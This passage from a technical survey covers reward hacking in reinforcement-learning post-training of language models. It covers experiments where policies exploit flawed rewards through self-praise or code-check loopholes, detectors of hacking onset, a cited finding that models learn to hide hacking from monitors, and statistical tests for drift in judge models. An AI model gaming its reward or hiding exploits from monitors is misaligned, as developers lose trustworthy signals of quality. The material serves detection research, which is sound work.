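A held-out evaluation runs the policy at intervals on separate tasks and grades the answers with something other than the training reward. Its score should fall behind the reward when the policy exploits the scorer, and it measures quality more directly than the signs above. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and the evaluation score falls, Verma advises checking each component of the reward first and then auditing the model's behaviour.

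Testing a policy on new prompts is not enough to detect overoptimisation if the same reward model grades the responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for training a language model, recorded a reward-model score on held-out prompts every five steps. This score can show whether progress extends beyond the training prompts, but an overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too.

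Small evaluations also produce false alarms. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the comparison was expanded to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500. Even 500 questions leave some noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same model twice on a 500-problem mathematics test, with four answers per problem, and got 74.85% and 73.90%.

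*EvalStop* (2026) gives error rates for stopping runs early on a platform that trains models for many customers. A detector based on held-out evaluation had 98.3% precision and a 1.5% false-alarm rate. A detector that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the reward-hacking runs and flagged 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs.

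The high precision depends partly on how common hacking was in the test. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 runs go wrong and the detector catches them all. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it also flags about 15 of the 980 healthy runs, so its precision is only 58%. A held-out evaluation can find only the failures it measures, as the GPT-4o update showed with sycophancy.

### Six runs with a known flaw

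To compare detectors, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) produced such runs by adding a flaw to the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a particular feature, such as praise of the response's own quality, and added 0.5 to the reward when the feature was present. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

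The researchers determined the onset from two measurements: the average difference between the full reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring responses in which a separate pattern-matching program detected the feature. They averaged each measurement over five steps and recorded the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the difference and from 15% to 30% for the share. They used the most frequent result as the reference onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

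| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Range | Best agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions: certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions: three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Health: certain closing phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| Health: warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
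| Health: self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |

The rubric score cancels out of the first measurement, so the result is half the share of responses that earned the bonus, and a difference of 0.08 means that 16% of them did. The onset therefore marks the spread of the feature, whether or not quality has fallen. Five of the researchers also labelled 120 responses without knowing which step each came from, and they largely agreed on whether the feature was absent, emerging or dominant. This supports the claim that people can see the feature, but the researchers warn against treating the onsets as human ground truth.

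The policy began exploiting features earlier if they often accompanied good answers at the start of training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each task. The three-part format spread slowly, probably because the small model could not produce it reliably. When the researchers asked for the format, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

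The detectors had access to the prompts, responses, rewards and rubrics, but not the separate scores. The researchers' own detector was an agent, a language model that could open any part of the log and run calculations on it. It compared early and late responses, picked a candidate feature, measured how common that feature was, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread. The researchers compared this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested two fixed monitors, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's written reasoning. Only one of the monitors had access to the rewards.

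| Detector | Total error in steps | Total error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217, over three runs | 172, over three runs | 3 |
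| Fixed monitor that sees rewards | 300, over three runs | 255, over three runs | 3 |

Guessing the same step for every run would give a total error of at least 964, reached with any step from 116 to 301, so all the agents got real information from the logs. The specialised agent did better than Claude Code with the same language model, which suggests that its search procedure helped. It cost only about five cents per run. The fixed monitors cost less than a cent but were unstable. When the researchers repeated the test on four of the runs, the no-reward monitor's estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 160 steps, compared with 8 for the best agent.

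Still, the agents read each log after the run had finished, so these errors don't measure detection delay. The agents could use responses from step 600 to work out what had begun at step 100, whereas an alarm during training would have to rely on the early, weak signs alone. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained hacking. The detector comparison left out the two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, though they would have been a natural check for false alarms.

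An agent can also correctly identify when a change began but get its cause wrong. The agent with Qwen3.5-397B reported that self-praise on health questions began at step 459, one step from the reference, but attributed the self-praise to a formatting template. A developer who acted on that report would have changed the wrong part of the reward.

The same experiment shows that the choice of held-out evaluation can determine whether a decline is visible. The self-praise run on instructions lowered the model's score on a strict instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

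### Predicting the onset before training

Some developers know that their training environment has a loophole but can't easily close it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict, before anyone runs a given training recipe, when the policy will start to rely on such a loophole. The models in the study learned to write code and could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by exploiting the check, for instance by writing a test that any program would pass. The paper defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the check.

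*SimHack* doesn't simulate the neural network. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities that the policy's response will be correct, a hack or something else, starting from estimates based on samples from the untrained policy. At each simulated step, the program picks problems in the order the recipe prescribes, draws responses from these probabilities and updates them:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

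The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds tendencies that spread from other problems. Both depend on the responses just drawn, weighted by their rewards relative to the group, as in GRPO. Suppose a problem starts at 30% correct, 2% hack and 68% other. If α is 1.5 and β is 0.01 for hacks, and nothing else changes, the hack's weight becomes 1.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04, which is a probability of 3.9% after rescaling. The program applies an update of this form to log-odds. Repeated simulations give a range of possible onsets.

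The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and number of responses per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary so much between runs.

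The test covered only eight recipes, and for one of them both methods had zero error, probably because no run reached the threshold and the onset defaulted to the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. Its advantage over five real runs also nearly disappears for early onsets. A cautious developer would want to know the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack, and the simulator's loss on that measure was 0.079, against 0.083 for the real runs.

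The predictions are useful for choosing between recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves computation when comparing around three or more recipes, not counting the computation needed to sample the initial policy. The researchers used it to select four problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because correct answers become rare once only hard problems remain. The initial rate of hacking did not predict the onset well.

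However, *SimHack* predicts only hacks that the developers can already recognise. Its data come from programs that ran every response against a full set of hidden tests and checked for two known loopholes. The new recipes also used the same pool of problems. A developer with an open-ended task and an unknown flaw in the judge would have no such data to fit the simulator to.

### Checking a judge against an answer key

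In their main experiment, described earlier, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the reward gap at each of the 100 training steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems, and the training program checked every answer against the key, 25,600 in total. The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the judge slightly underrated the policy, by about the same amount throughout.

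A second judge used the same underlying model but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions. Its gap was about twice as large, between −0.09 and −0.13, yet the policy trained with it was not significantly worse. So the size of a steady gap is a poor predictor of harm. A gap that changes during training is more worrying because it means the policy is moving toward responses on which the judge makes different errors.

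The experiment also shows how a surface sign such as answer length could mislead an operator into suspecting padding. With the first judge, the average answer on a held-out test grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. The longer answers probably reflected better problem-solving, because answers also grew to 1,049 tokens when the answer key supplied the reward.

This check needs a cheap, reliable measure of each response's quality that doesn't depend on the reward model. Known answers provide this for mathematics problems, and thorough tests provide it for code. For advice or essays, the standard is human judgement, so developers have to pay for the fresh labels that the check was supposed to replace. Developers can also use known answers or tests directly as the reward, so the check is available mainly where a reward model is least necessary.

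A judge validated on mathematics may be less reliable on other subjects. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge on stored answers from other models, using a calibration fitted to mathematics. The average difference between the judge's stated probability and the actual accuracy was 0.05 on mathematics, 0.07 to 0.09 on three other subjects, and 0.14 on code. Answers in all of these areas can be checked, so the test doesn't measure how the judge would behave on tasks without checkable answers.

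### Whether internal signals can replace fresh labels

Some of these signs, such as disagreement and outliers, come from the training system itself and need no new human judgements. Relying on them alone assumes that exploiting a reward model always leaves a measurable trace, that a threshold learned from past runs works on new ones, and that the trace remains after developers begin to act on it.

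Exploiting a reward model plausibly leaves a trace, because it often produces unusual responses on which scorers disagree. But if all the scorers share an error, responses that exploit it can look ordinary. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a scorer compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Flattery is common in ordinary text, so it may not be an outlier, and reward models trained on labels that favour it will agree on a high score. Developers can reduce this risk by using scorers with different training data, but all of them still depend on human judgements, which may have the same bias.

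Thresholds are also hard to validate. Shihab and colleagues tuned theirs on labelled failures, and Wang, Hao and colleagues tested their agent on features chosen for the experiment that are easy to see in the text. Accuracy on such cases is weak evidence that a method will catch a new kind of failure. Miao and colleagues' 1% rule avoids tuning, but it controls only how often the starting model's responses would count as unusual. A policy that learns a better way to answer may also produce unusual responses and trigger a false alarm. To measure how often this happens, developers need labels to confirm which runs are healthy.

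A signal can also become less reliable once developers act on it. Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses both as a diagnostic and as a penalty in the reward. The penalty makes training favour high-scoring responses that stay close to the starting model's, including any exploits that do so, and a short distance becomes weaker evidence of quality. Deng and colleagues cite a related finding by Baker and colleagues from 2025, that models can learn to hide their reward hacking when a monitor's verdict is part of the reward. Choosing the run with the fewest alarms from a set of twenty has a similar but milder effect. A signal stays more reliable if developers leave it out of both the reward and the choice between runs.

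Internal signals are therefore better suited to deciding when to collect labels than to replacing them. A check can require fairly few labels. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the mean squared difference between reward and correctness was 0.077. With that much variation, about 115 independently drawn answers would be enough to estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Open-ended tasks would need more, because human judgements of the answers are noisier than an answer key.

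At least part of each labeling batch has to come from a random sample of what the policy currently writes, because an operator who labels only the responses that a signal flags will never find the errors that the signal misses. Labeling only flagged responses may also be no more efficient. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using ensemble disagreement to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random.

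## Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Suppose the mean reward of a training run falls by a tenth overnight. The policy may have gotten worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Many developers use a judge hosted by a provider, who can replace the model or change its settings without notice. Editing the judge's prompt can also change its scores. Developers need to identify the cause because restoring an earlier policy won't fix a stricter judge, and a real decline will continue if they blame the judge for it.

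*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes training a model to generate pictures of people wearing chosen clothes. The judge marked 11–14% of rubric items as failed in the first 19 steps, 3% at step 40, when the reward peaked, and 19% at the end. The paper concludes that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. But the images were different at each stage, so a real decline in quality could also have produced these numbers. Scoring the step-40 images again at the end of the run would have shown whether the judge still rated them as before.

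### Re-scoring stored solutions

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation have long used this kind of check. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them with an objective function, and alters and combines the better ones to produce the next generation. If the objective changes during the run, perhaps because a factory machine breaks down, the recorded scores no longer apply. *Evolutionary dynamic optimization* (Nguyen, Yang and Branke, 2012) surveys ways to detect such changes. By far the most common is to re-evaluate a few stored solutions, called detectors, at regular intervals. A stored solution stays the same, so if its score goes from 8.2 to 7.5, the objective must have changed.

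Detectors can be the best solutions found so far, random solutions or points on a regular grid. Each one requires an extra evaluation every time the algorithm checks for a change, so most algorithms use one or a few. One is enough if a change affects every solution, but if it affects only 5% of the possible solutions, five detectors chosen at random have a 77% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 detectors. Nguyen and colleagues found that a few detectors are enough in the default settings of most benchmark problems, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence that an algorithm can notice a local change.

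Noise causes the opposite error, a false alarm. If the objective returns a slightly different score each time, a detector's score can move even though the objective hasn't changed, and the algorithm reacts unnecessarily. Other algorithms avoid the extra evaluations by monitoring their own progress, for instance by checking for a drop in the average of the best scores. According to Nguyen and colleagues, these methods can raise false alarms and aren't guaranteed to detect a change. An operator who watches only the reward curve runs the same two risks.

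A language-model judge often scores the same response differently on different calls, and a new version may treat only some kinds of response differently. A single changed score is therefore weak evidence that the judge has changed, and operators need a statistical test that combines many scores.

### A test that operators can check at any time

A simple approach compares the judge's recent scores on stored responses with its original scores, and raises an alarm if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. This 5% applies to a single test, so an operator who repeats the test after every new score gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Li ran a repeated z-test of this kind on simulated streams in which the judge never changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

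Li proposes an anytime-valid test, which keeps its false-alarm rate however often the operator looks at the result. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed:

1. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside an anchor set with human scores between 0 and 1. The judge scores every anchor, and the program converts the difference between judge and human into a rescaled gap, g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2. The gap is 0.5 when the two agree. The average over all anchors is the baseline, q₀.
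2. At fixed intervals, such as after every fifth ordinary response, the program draws an anchor at random and the current judge scores it again.
3. The program calculates e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g), where λ is the size of the bet. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to be below q₀ and e tends to be above 1.
4. The program multiplies all the values of e so far. This product, called the wealth, starts at 1.
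5. The program raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q₀ on average, so e averages 1 and the bet is fair. This remains true if λ varies, provided the program chooses each bet before it sees the next score. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. Because this limit covers the whole run, the operator can check the wealth after every score.

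A second wealth process with the sign reversed, e = 1 + λ(g − q₀), detects a more lenient judge. Each criterion needs both processes, so a judge that scores five criteria needs ten. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below α, Li sets the threshold at 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria. With five criteria and α = 10%, the threshold is 100.

An example without noise shows how quickly evidence builds up. Suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.15 on every anchor. The rescaled gap falls by half as much, 0.075, so with λ = 1 each re-score multiplies the wealth by 1.075. The wealth passes 100 after 64 re-scores, since 1.075⁶⁴ is about 102. If the program re-scores one anchor for every five ordinary responses, the alarm comes after 320 responses. The same calculation for other changes gives:

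| Judge harsher by | Re-scores needed | Responses, at one anchor in 5 | Responses, at one anchor in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.15 | 64 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 0.07 | 134 | 670 | 2,680 |
| 0.03 | 310 | 1,550 | 6,200 |

Larger bets detect a change faster but are riskier. If q₀ is 0.5, a bet of λ = 2 needs only 33 re-scores to detect the 0.15 change. But with that bet, if the judge gives full marks to an anchor that people scored zero, g is 1, e is 0, and the wealth stays at zero for good. Li's program chooses the size of each bet from the earlier gaps.

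The guarantee also depends on an accurate baseline. Li treats q₀ as exact because the program has stored the original judge's score for every anchor. This is correct if the judge always gives the same response the same score. If its scores vary between calls, a baseline from a single pass will be slightly off, and over a very long run that error could build up into a false alarm. Averaging several calls per anchor at the start reduces this risk.

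### Deciding between the judge and the system

Li combines the anchors with a main monitor that tracks the quality of the system, meaning the model under evaluation. A cheap judge scores every response and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. The main monitor raises an alarm if the average score for some kind of response falls more than 0.05 below its initial level. But a change in the strong judge can also cause this alarm, so the program waits to see whether the anchors confirm it. The length of the wait is called the guard window. The rule gives one of three verdicts:

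- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within the guard window after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't within the window, the verdict is that the system has got worse.

If the judge and the system change at once, the rule attributes the alarm to the judge alone. Li chose this deliberately, because an alarm based on a changed judge is no longer reliable evidence about the system. The operator has to establish a new baseline for the judge before checking the system again.

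### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on ratings of assistant responses (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. One of the changes was a real replacement of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on any criterion. Detection depended strongly on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored them:

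| Anchors | Frequency | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 items | 100% (60 of 60) | 83% (50 of 60) |

The low figure for sparse anchors is to be expected, because one anchor per 20 items allows only 45 re-scores in the 900 items after the change, and the noise-free example needs 134 to detect a shift of 0.07. With the largest anchor budget, the median detection delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR.

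Li also compared the method with Page-Hinkley, a classical test based on work from 1954. Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from a baseline, usually after subtracting a small allowance for noise, and raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. Its threshold came from 60 extra streams without drift, which the betting method doesn't need. All three methods received the same anchor scores:

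| Dataset and method | False alarms | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: betting | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| HelpSteer2: Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| HelpSteer2: repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| TL;DR: betting | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| TL;DR: Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |
| TL;DR: repeated z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |

The detection rate for the new version on HelpSteer2 is 97% rather than 100%, probably because it leaves out two runs in which the alarm came before the change. On that dataset, Page-Hinkley detected the new version no more often than it raised false alarms. Its sensitivity depends on its settings, so the comparison doesn't rule out better results with different ones.

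The new Gemini version was more lenient, and the main monitor detects only falling scores, so this change couldn't trigger it or test whether the rule mistakes a changed judge for a changed system. To test that, Li gave the same judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23. With 200 anchors, one anchor per five items, and a guard window of 50, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 10 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 3 of 60 on TL;DR. A window of 300 reduced these errors to 3 and 0. A longer window delays the verdict but needs no extra human labels.

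The rule did much worse with sparse anchors. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors, one per 20 items, the main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchors did, and the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. In those runs, an operator following the rule would have rolled back a healthy model. Giving the main monitor more data makes this error more likely unless the anchors get more data too.

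With the larger anchor budget, monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points. The main monitor still missed 17 of 60 real declines in the system on HelpSteer2 and 2 of 60 on TL;DR.

### Using anchors in a training run

Li's study is a single-author preprint about evaluating a deployed product. It involved no reinforcement learning, so the method's usefulness in a training run is an inference. The anchor half should still work in training, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the policy writes. The main monitor would need a new design, because it only detects scores below their initial level. Scores normally rise during training, so a policy could lose most of its progress without triggering it.

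Anchors could add fairly little computation to training because the judge already scores so many responses. Suppose each step has 512 responses and the program adds ten anchors, which is about 2% more judge calls. In the noise-free example, the program would take seven steps to detect a judge that is harsher by 0.15 and fourteen to detect one that is harsher by 0.07. Noise would lengthen these delays. People need to label the anchors only once, as long as the anchor set remains suitable.

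*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) comes closer to this use. It describes a protocol for a safety judge whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. After a version update, developers rescore all the offline test items with the new judge, check whether the existing decision threshold still satisfies the rule that produced it, and repeat the training runs with the new version. They don't automatically move the threshold. For version 1.14.0, reapplying the rule would have moved the threshold to 0.86 because of only one or two calibration items, loosening the safety check without any real change in the judge. The protocol depends on developers knowing when the judge has changed, whereas anchors are meant to reveal a change that nobody announced.

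### Changes of origin, order and resolution

The anchor test looks only at average scores, but a judge can change in ways that leave its average almost the same. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change with a simple model of how a judge reaches a score:

score = f(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

The z values are the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w show how much each quality counts, b is an offset, and f converts the total to the rating scale.

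| Kind of change | What changes | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset b | Scores move together and keep their order | Calibrate on anchors |
| Order | The weights w | Some pairs swap places | Score the items again, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | The slope of f | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

A change in a judge's weights can reverse the order of two proposals. Suppose the first has 0.9 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, and the second has 0.5 and 0.8. A judge that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives them 0.72 and 0.59. If the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, the scores become 0.54 and 0.68, and the second proposal ranks higher. No formula can convert old scores to new ones in general, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new ones.

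Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on GRPO's update, as explained earlier. It matters if the program compares rewards with a fixed number, for example to remove prompts that have become too easy. A change in how the judge ranks responses is more serious because the policy starts to learn different behaviour.

The three version changes in Zhang and Yang's main tests include one of each kind. The move from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 was mainly a change of origin, though it also reordered some research proposals. Running the same Qwen version twice changed 24–29% of the proposals in the top 30%, and changing the version added about 12 percentage points to this turnover. The version change added 35 points for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

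The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 mainly affected how the judge ordered the proposals. On average, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. A monitor that tracked only the average could easily have missed this.

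Gemma 4's scores also agreed most closely with the reviewers' soundness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A changed judge may be better than the old one, so an operator who always restores the old version will sometimes reject an improvement. Even when the new version is better, its scores shouldn't be plotted on the same chart as the old version's.

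Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its scores no longer distinguished most proposals from one another. This problem wasn't visible in its written comments, which were still specific to each proposal. Its lists of defects even separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than those of version 3.1. Changing the sampling temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The prompt is therefore part of the judge, and a new version needs testing with the prompt that will be used in training.

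With GRPO, such a loss of resolution could do more harm than weaken the signal. Suppose each of 16 responses to a prompt independently has a 93% chance of getting the usual score. In 31% of groups, all the scores are the same and the group provides no learning signal. In another 38%, exactly one response differs. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that response gets an adjusted value of +3.9 or −3.9, even if the difference is noise.

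Calibration can correct the average score without correcting individual scores. Zhang and Yang used all the pool's proposals to fit a straight line from old scores to new ones. For both Qwen and Gemma, the line explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed. Giving both versions the same background facts closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The versions would probably disagree even if they had the same information.

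### An audit before changing judges

Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge scores anything important. Their 48 anchors were 12 clean proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The audit first checks whether the new judge can still tell proposals apart. The judge fails if more than half of its scores are the same, or if the average difference between clean and flawed proposals is below 0.30 standard deviations. If it passes, the audit compares how the old and new versions rank the proposals. If the versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, the developer should score the items again or keep the old judge. Otherwise, if they disagree on more than 10% of decisions to accept or reject, the developer should calibrate the scores.

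The researchers settled these thresholds after seeing most of the data from the three open-weight pairs, then tested two of the checks on new pairs. On the anchors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash. Both newer judges could still tell clean proposals from flawed ones, and the audit recommended calibration.

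That recommendation depends on leaving out the ranking check. On single calls, the rank correlation between the two GPT versions was 0.85, while the versions' correlations with themselves were 0.89 and 0.92. Under a literal reading of the ranking rule, the developer would have had to score everything again. In all three open-weight pairs, including Qwen, the versions also agreed less with each other than with themselves. A rule that flags almost every replacement doesn't help much in choosing a remedy, so a developer would also want to know how large the drop in agreement is.

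The audit can be smaller if the judge is healthy. About 24 anchors usually led to the same verdict as all 48, provided they included both clean and flawed examples. When the researchers picked eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the selections had too few clean or flawed examples to measure the difference between the two.

### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined version changes on a different task. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study had planned five comparisons between an older and a newer model, and the average score changed in all of them:

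| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. Zhang and Yang also found shifts in both directions, so developers can't correct for drift in advance by assuming that newer judges are harsher.

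Correlation with human scores would not have revealed these offsets. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 across the twelve judges, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Correlation depends on whether a judge gives higher scores to the essays that people rate higher, so shifting every score by the same amount does not change it. A developer who compares two versions only by correlation could swap one for the other without noticing that the average score had moved by more than a tenth of the scale.

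Sunkavalli also tested how many essays an operator needs to detect a change. Both versions score the same essays, and the operator runs a paired t-test on the differences. Pairing removes the variation in quality between essays, which would otherwise hide a small shift. Twenty essays, each scored three times by each version, were enough to detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. This test suits a single comparison at a known version change. An operator who doesn't know when a change might happen has to test repeatedly, and needs a method such as Li's to control false alarms.

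Calibration worked better for averages than for individual essays here too. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on an individual essay from 191 points to 160. Across the update to Sonnet 4.6, the same kind of correction removed nearly all of the apparent 133-point decline in the group's average. For a policy trained with GRPO, the remaining error on individual essays matters more than the average.

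The study is another single-author preprint. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses in advance but added the tests of calibration and monitoring later. All the judges ran on one platform, so a shift could come from the platform's software or from the model, though either would change a training reward.

### Pinning the judge

Developers can prevent most unplanned scorer changes by pinning the judge, which means fixing its exact version, prompt and settings for the whole run. The most secure way is to download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where they can keep its parameters fixed. Many providers offer dated versions of their models, but Zhang and Yang warn that a provider can still change how it runs them.

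A provider can also withdraw a model. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored any of the English essays intended for the analysis. To catch quiet changes in behaviour, the study had set up a test in which every judge scored the same 12 essays at intervals, at temperature zero. All 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed, which made the withdrawal obvious, but a quiet change would have been harder to spot. Developers who rely on a provider's judge would benefit from testing a replacement before they need it.

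If a judge has to change during a run, one version should score all the responses to a given prompt. Suppose four responses are equally good, and the old judge gives two of them 0.70 while a harsher new judge gives the others 0.55. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the responses scored by the old judge and discourages the others. This could happen unnoticed if a provider gradually moves its traffic to a new version.

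Pinning also has a drawback, because a fixed judge keeps its errors and the policy has the whole run to find and exploit them. Anchors can't detect this exploitation.

### Keeping the anchors representative

Anchors are good for detecting a change but can be misleading about its size. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but only 0.11 on the larger pool. The GPT pair differed by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions for the anchors and 33% for the pool. A developer who corrected every reward by the amount measured on the anchors would have overcorrected Gemma and undercorrected GPT.

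Averaging can also dilute a local change, as it does for detectors in evolutionary optimisation. Suppose a tenth of the anchors are about code, and the judge becomes harsher by 0.3 on code alone. The average over all anchors falls by only 0.03, and the noise-free test needs 310 re-scores to detect the change. Li combines anchors from all topics and acknowledges this weakness. Testing each topic separately would avoid the dilution, but each test would have fewer anchors and need a higher threshold.

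Recent responses from the policy can make up for some of this. The training program already stores their scores, so the operator can have the current judge score a sample again and compare the new scores with the old ones. This measures how the judge has changed on the kind of response the policy now produces, and it needs no human labels. But a comparison with the previous day's scores would miss slow changes in the judge, so a fixed anchor set is still useful.

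In Li's test, each human label appears in both the baseline and the new gap, so the labels cancel out on average, and the expected value of g − q₀ is half the average difference between the judge's new and old scores. An operator can therefore detect without any labels that a judge has changed, but needs them to tell whether it has moved closer to human judgement or further away.

Labels become less reliable for this as they age. In the earlier example, people came to expect sources in an answer. If a developer edits the judge's prompt to match, the anchors correctly trigger an alarm because the judge has changed. But the judge now appears less accurate against the old labels, even though it matches people's current wishes better. Li leaves open how often operators should renew the labels.

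Anchors can also leak into a new judge's training data. In Zhang and Yang's study, Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the two versions' scores differed more on the recognised ones. Those proposals were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause. Keeping the anchors private and regularly replacing some would reduce the risk. The current judge should score the replacements before it is retired, so that they have a baseline.

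## Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Developers can retrain the reward model during training on responses from the current policy, which limits how long the policy can exploit the same errors. This is a deliberate change to the scorer, so average rewards from before and after it are not directly comparable.

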